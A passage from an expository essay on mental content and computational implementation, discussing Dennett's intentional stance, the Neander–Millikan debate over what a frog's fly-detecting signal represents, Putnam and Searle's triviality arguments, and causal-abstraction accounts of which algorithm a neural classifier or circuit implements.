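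Instrumentalists, by contrast, treat the attribution of concepts and beliefs as a tool for prediction. The usual starting point is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which one predicts what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For an instrumentalist, "the farmer has the concept of a cow but sees badly" is the right way to explain the farmer's errors because it is short and predicts well. A complete list of everything the farmer would call a cow might be slightly more accurate, but nobody could use it. On this view, if two descriptions predict equally well and are equally easy to use, there is no further fact about which is true.

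Instrumentalists can be interested in a model's internals, since these may improve predictions. They could accept the attention heads that Li and colleagues found as evidence that a network follows a rule, even though the heads work against it. But they would see no reason to think that two perfectly matched classifiers differ in concept unless the difference helped to predict something else, such as how they would respond to damage or retraining. This is the view's main attraction for engineers. Its main drawback is that Block's machine would have real beliefs, since treating it as a sensible person would be the best way to predict its replies.

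### What does the frog's signal represent?

In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that some cells in a frog's eye respond to small dark objects moving across its field of view. The frog snaps at such objects, which in a pond are usually flies and other edible insects. It also snaps at a small pellet rolled past it. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether the signal that triggers the snap represents a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing.

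| What the signal represents | Snap at a fly | Snap at an edible beetle | Snap at a pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | Correct | Mistake | Mistake |
| Food | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
| Small dark moving thing | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The pellet, unlike the cow on sand, is easy to obtain, and everyone knows the frog will snap at it. The dispute continues because the snap alone doesn't show whether the frog has made a mistake. Perhaps biology could supply the standard that Kripke found missing in physics, by showing what the frog's visual system is for.

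Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan developed theories of this kind, in which what a state represents depends on the functions that natural selection gave to the parts involved. Neander looked at how the signal arises, drawing on experiments with toads. Toads snap at a thin strip moving lengthwise, like a worm, and mostly ignore the same strip when it moves sideways. Toads with damage to one part of the brain also snap at large moving objects. Scientists explain these results by how the visual system processes size, shape and motion. Whether the object is nutritious does not affect the cells in this system. Neander concluded that the signal represents a thing with certain visible features, so a healthy toad that snaps at a pellet has detected what its visual system is supposed to detect.

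Millikan looked at how the rest of the animal uses the signal. Snapping helped a frog's ancestors survive only when the object was digestible. The systems that control the tongue and stomach can perform their functions in the normal way only if food is present, so for Millikan the signal represents food and a frog that swallows a pellet has been misled. Millikan could object that, on Neander's theory, the frog sees correctly even when it starves on a diet of pellets.

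Both theories are compatible with the same wiring diagram, experiments and evolutionary history. Neander wanted content to help explain how an animal's perception works, so the best evidence of content is the mechanism that produces the signal. Millikan wanted it to help explain why the animal's behaviour succeeds, so what matters is how the animal uses the signal. They disagree about what content is supposed to explain, and more research on frogs is unlikely to settle that.

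Jerry Fodor's objection to all such theories was that selection cannot favor one description over another if both were true of the same objects throughout a species' history. For example, the frogs that ate small dark moving things were the same frogs that ate food. Neander replied that the descriptions have an order, because the visual system helps the frog get food by detecting small dark moving things, and not the reverse.

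People who agree about everything inside the cow classifier may still disagree in the same way about its concept. Training kept the weights that produced the right labels, and those weights worked by responding to grass, so someone who follows Neander will be inclined to say that the output represents grass. A follower of Millikan will ask what people use the output for. If farmers use it to count their cattle, then on that view it represents cows, and the classifier mislabels cows on sand.

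### When does a system run a particular computation?

All these arguments assume that there is a fact about which computation a system performs. On a simple account, an object performs a computation if we can match its physical states with the program's states so that they follow one another in the right order. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, on this account, every ordinary physical object performs every computation of a certain basic type.

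Suppose a program alternates between two states, A, B, A, B, A. A rock passes through five distinct physical states, r₁ to r₅, as its temperature drifts and its atoms move. If "A" stands for "r₁ or r₃ or r₅" and "B" for "r₂ or r₄", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B, A. John Searle made a similar point in 1992 about the wall behind his desk, arguing that it contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the structure of WordStar, a word-processing program.

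If the argument worked, asking which algorithm a classifier uses would be pointless, because it would use them all. David Chalmers replied that a genuine match must also cover what would have happened in other circumstances. A word processor would have displayed a different letter if someone had pressed a different key, and the wall has nothing corresponding to this. Chalmers also required that the program's state have several components, that each component match a separate part of the system, and that these parts affect one another as the program specifies.

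In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard make this reply precise. They describe the algorithm and the physical system as sets of variables, each with a rule for computing its value from others. One may first redescribe the system's variables without losing information, then group the new variables into larger steps. The system implements the algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the redescribed system, so that matching changes to both have the same effect.

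Whether two classifiers that agree on every input compute different concepts can depend heavily on which redescriptions are permitted. For example, two circuits each take two pairs of binary symbols and answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. They agree on all 16 possible inputs.

- The first circuit computes whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then outputs 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal.
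- The second circuit also computes whether the first pair matches (D₁), but nothing reads the result. Another part (D₂) works out the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it.

The second circuit has no part that records whether the second pair matches, but one can recover this by checking whether D₁ and D₂ are equal. For instance, if the first pair matches and the answer is "yes", the second pair must match too. One can therefore also describe the second circuit as containing both B₁ and B₂.

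Setting B₁ to 1 makes the first circuit behave as though its first pair matched. Setting D₁ to 1 in the second circuit has no effect on the output, so an experimenter also has to replace the rule for D₂ with "output 1 if the second pair matches". The circuits then give the same output again. Under the general definition, the second circuit implements the two-step algorithm, even though its output does not depend on its own record of the first pair. Many people would deny that it implements the algorithm, and someone who allowed only simpler redescriptions could agree with them.

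Without any restrictions, the problem that Putnam and Searle raised comes back. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the theorem by Sutter and colleagues is a stronger argument of the same type, because it holds even when the match must extend to hypothetical changes. They keep the liberal definition anyway because, they argue, it guarantees an experimenter complete control over the system in the algorithm's terms. They attribute the feeling that the second circuit "doesn't really" use the two-step algorithm to ideas about what makes a good explanation. It is hard to see what more someone could ask for if they wanted to explain only one fixed system at one time, with all its inputs and outputs specified.

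People nearly always want to predict the rest of a system's behaviour from a small sample, or to know what it will do after further training. Suppose a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces. If the child has learned the two-step algorithm and can tell up from down, the child should succeed with arrows as well. A child who can tell up from down but fails with arrows did not have a general representation of "same". On this account, some descriptions of a mechanism are better than others because they carry over to new cases, and they are most likely to do so when they use parts that already matter to how the system works.

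Geiger, Harding and Icard also face Kripke's problem of error. Suppose a network follows the two-step algorithm except that it treats one pair of different symbols as a match. A more complicated algorithm that includes this exception describes the network exactly, and by that description the network makes no mistake. We can say that it misrepresents the pair only if we prefer the simpler, less accurate algorithm. They suggest two possible reasons to prefer it. Simpler descriptions may predict more in the long run, or a larger system may treat the odd output as an error and correct it, which would bring the network closer to the simpler algorithm. Training corrects a classifier in this second way, but ambiguous data favour "grass" as strongly as "cow".

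Their emphasis on new cases gives a practical reason to care about mechanisms even when outputs agree. The difference between counting sides and counting corners doesn't matter if the two polygon programs will be used only on closed polygons. It does matter to someone who plans to extend them to open figures, because the program that counts sides will accept the letter Z as three-sided, while the one that counts corners will find only two and reject it.
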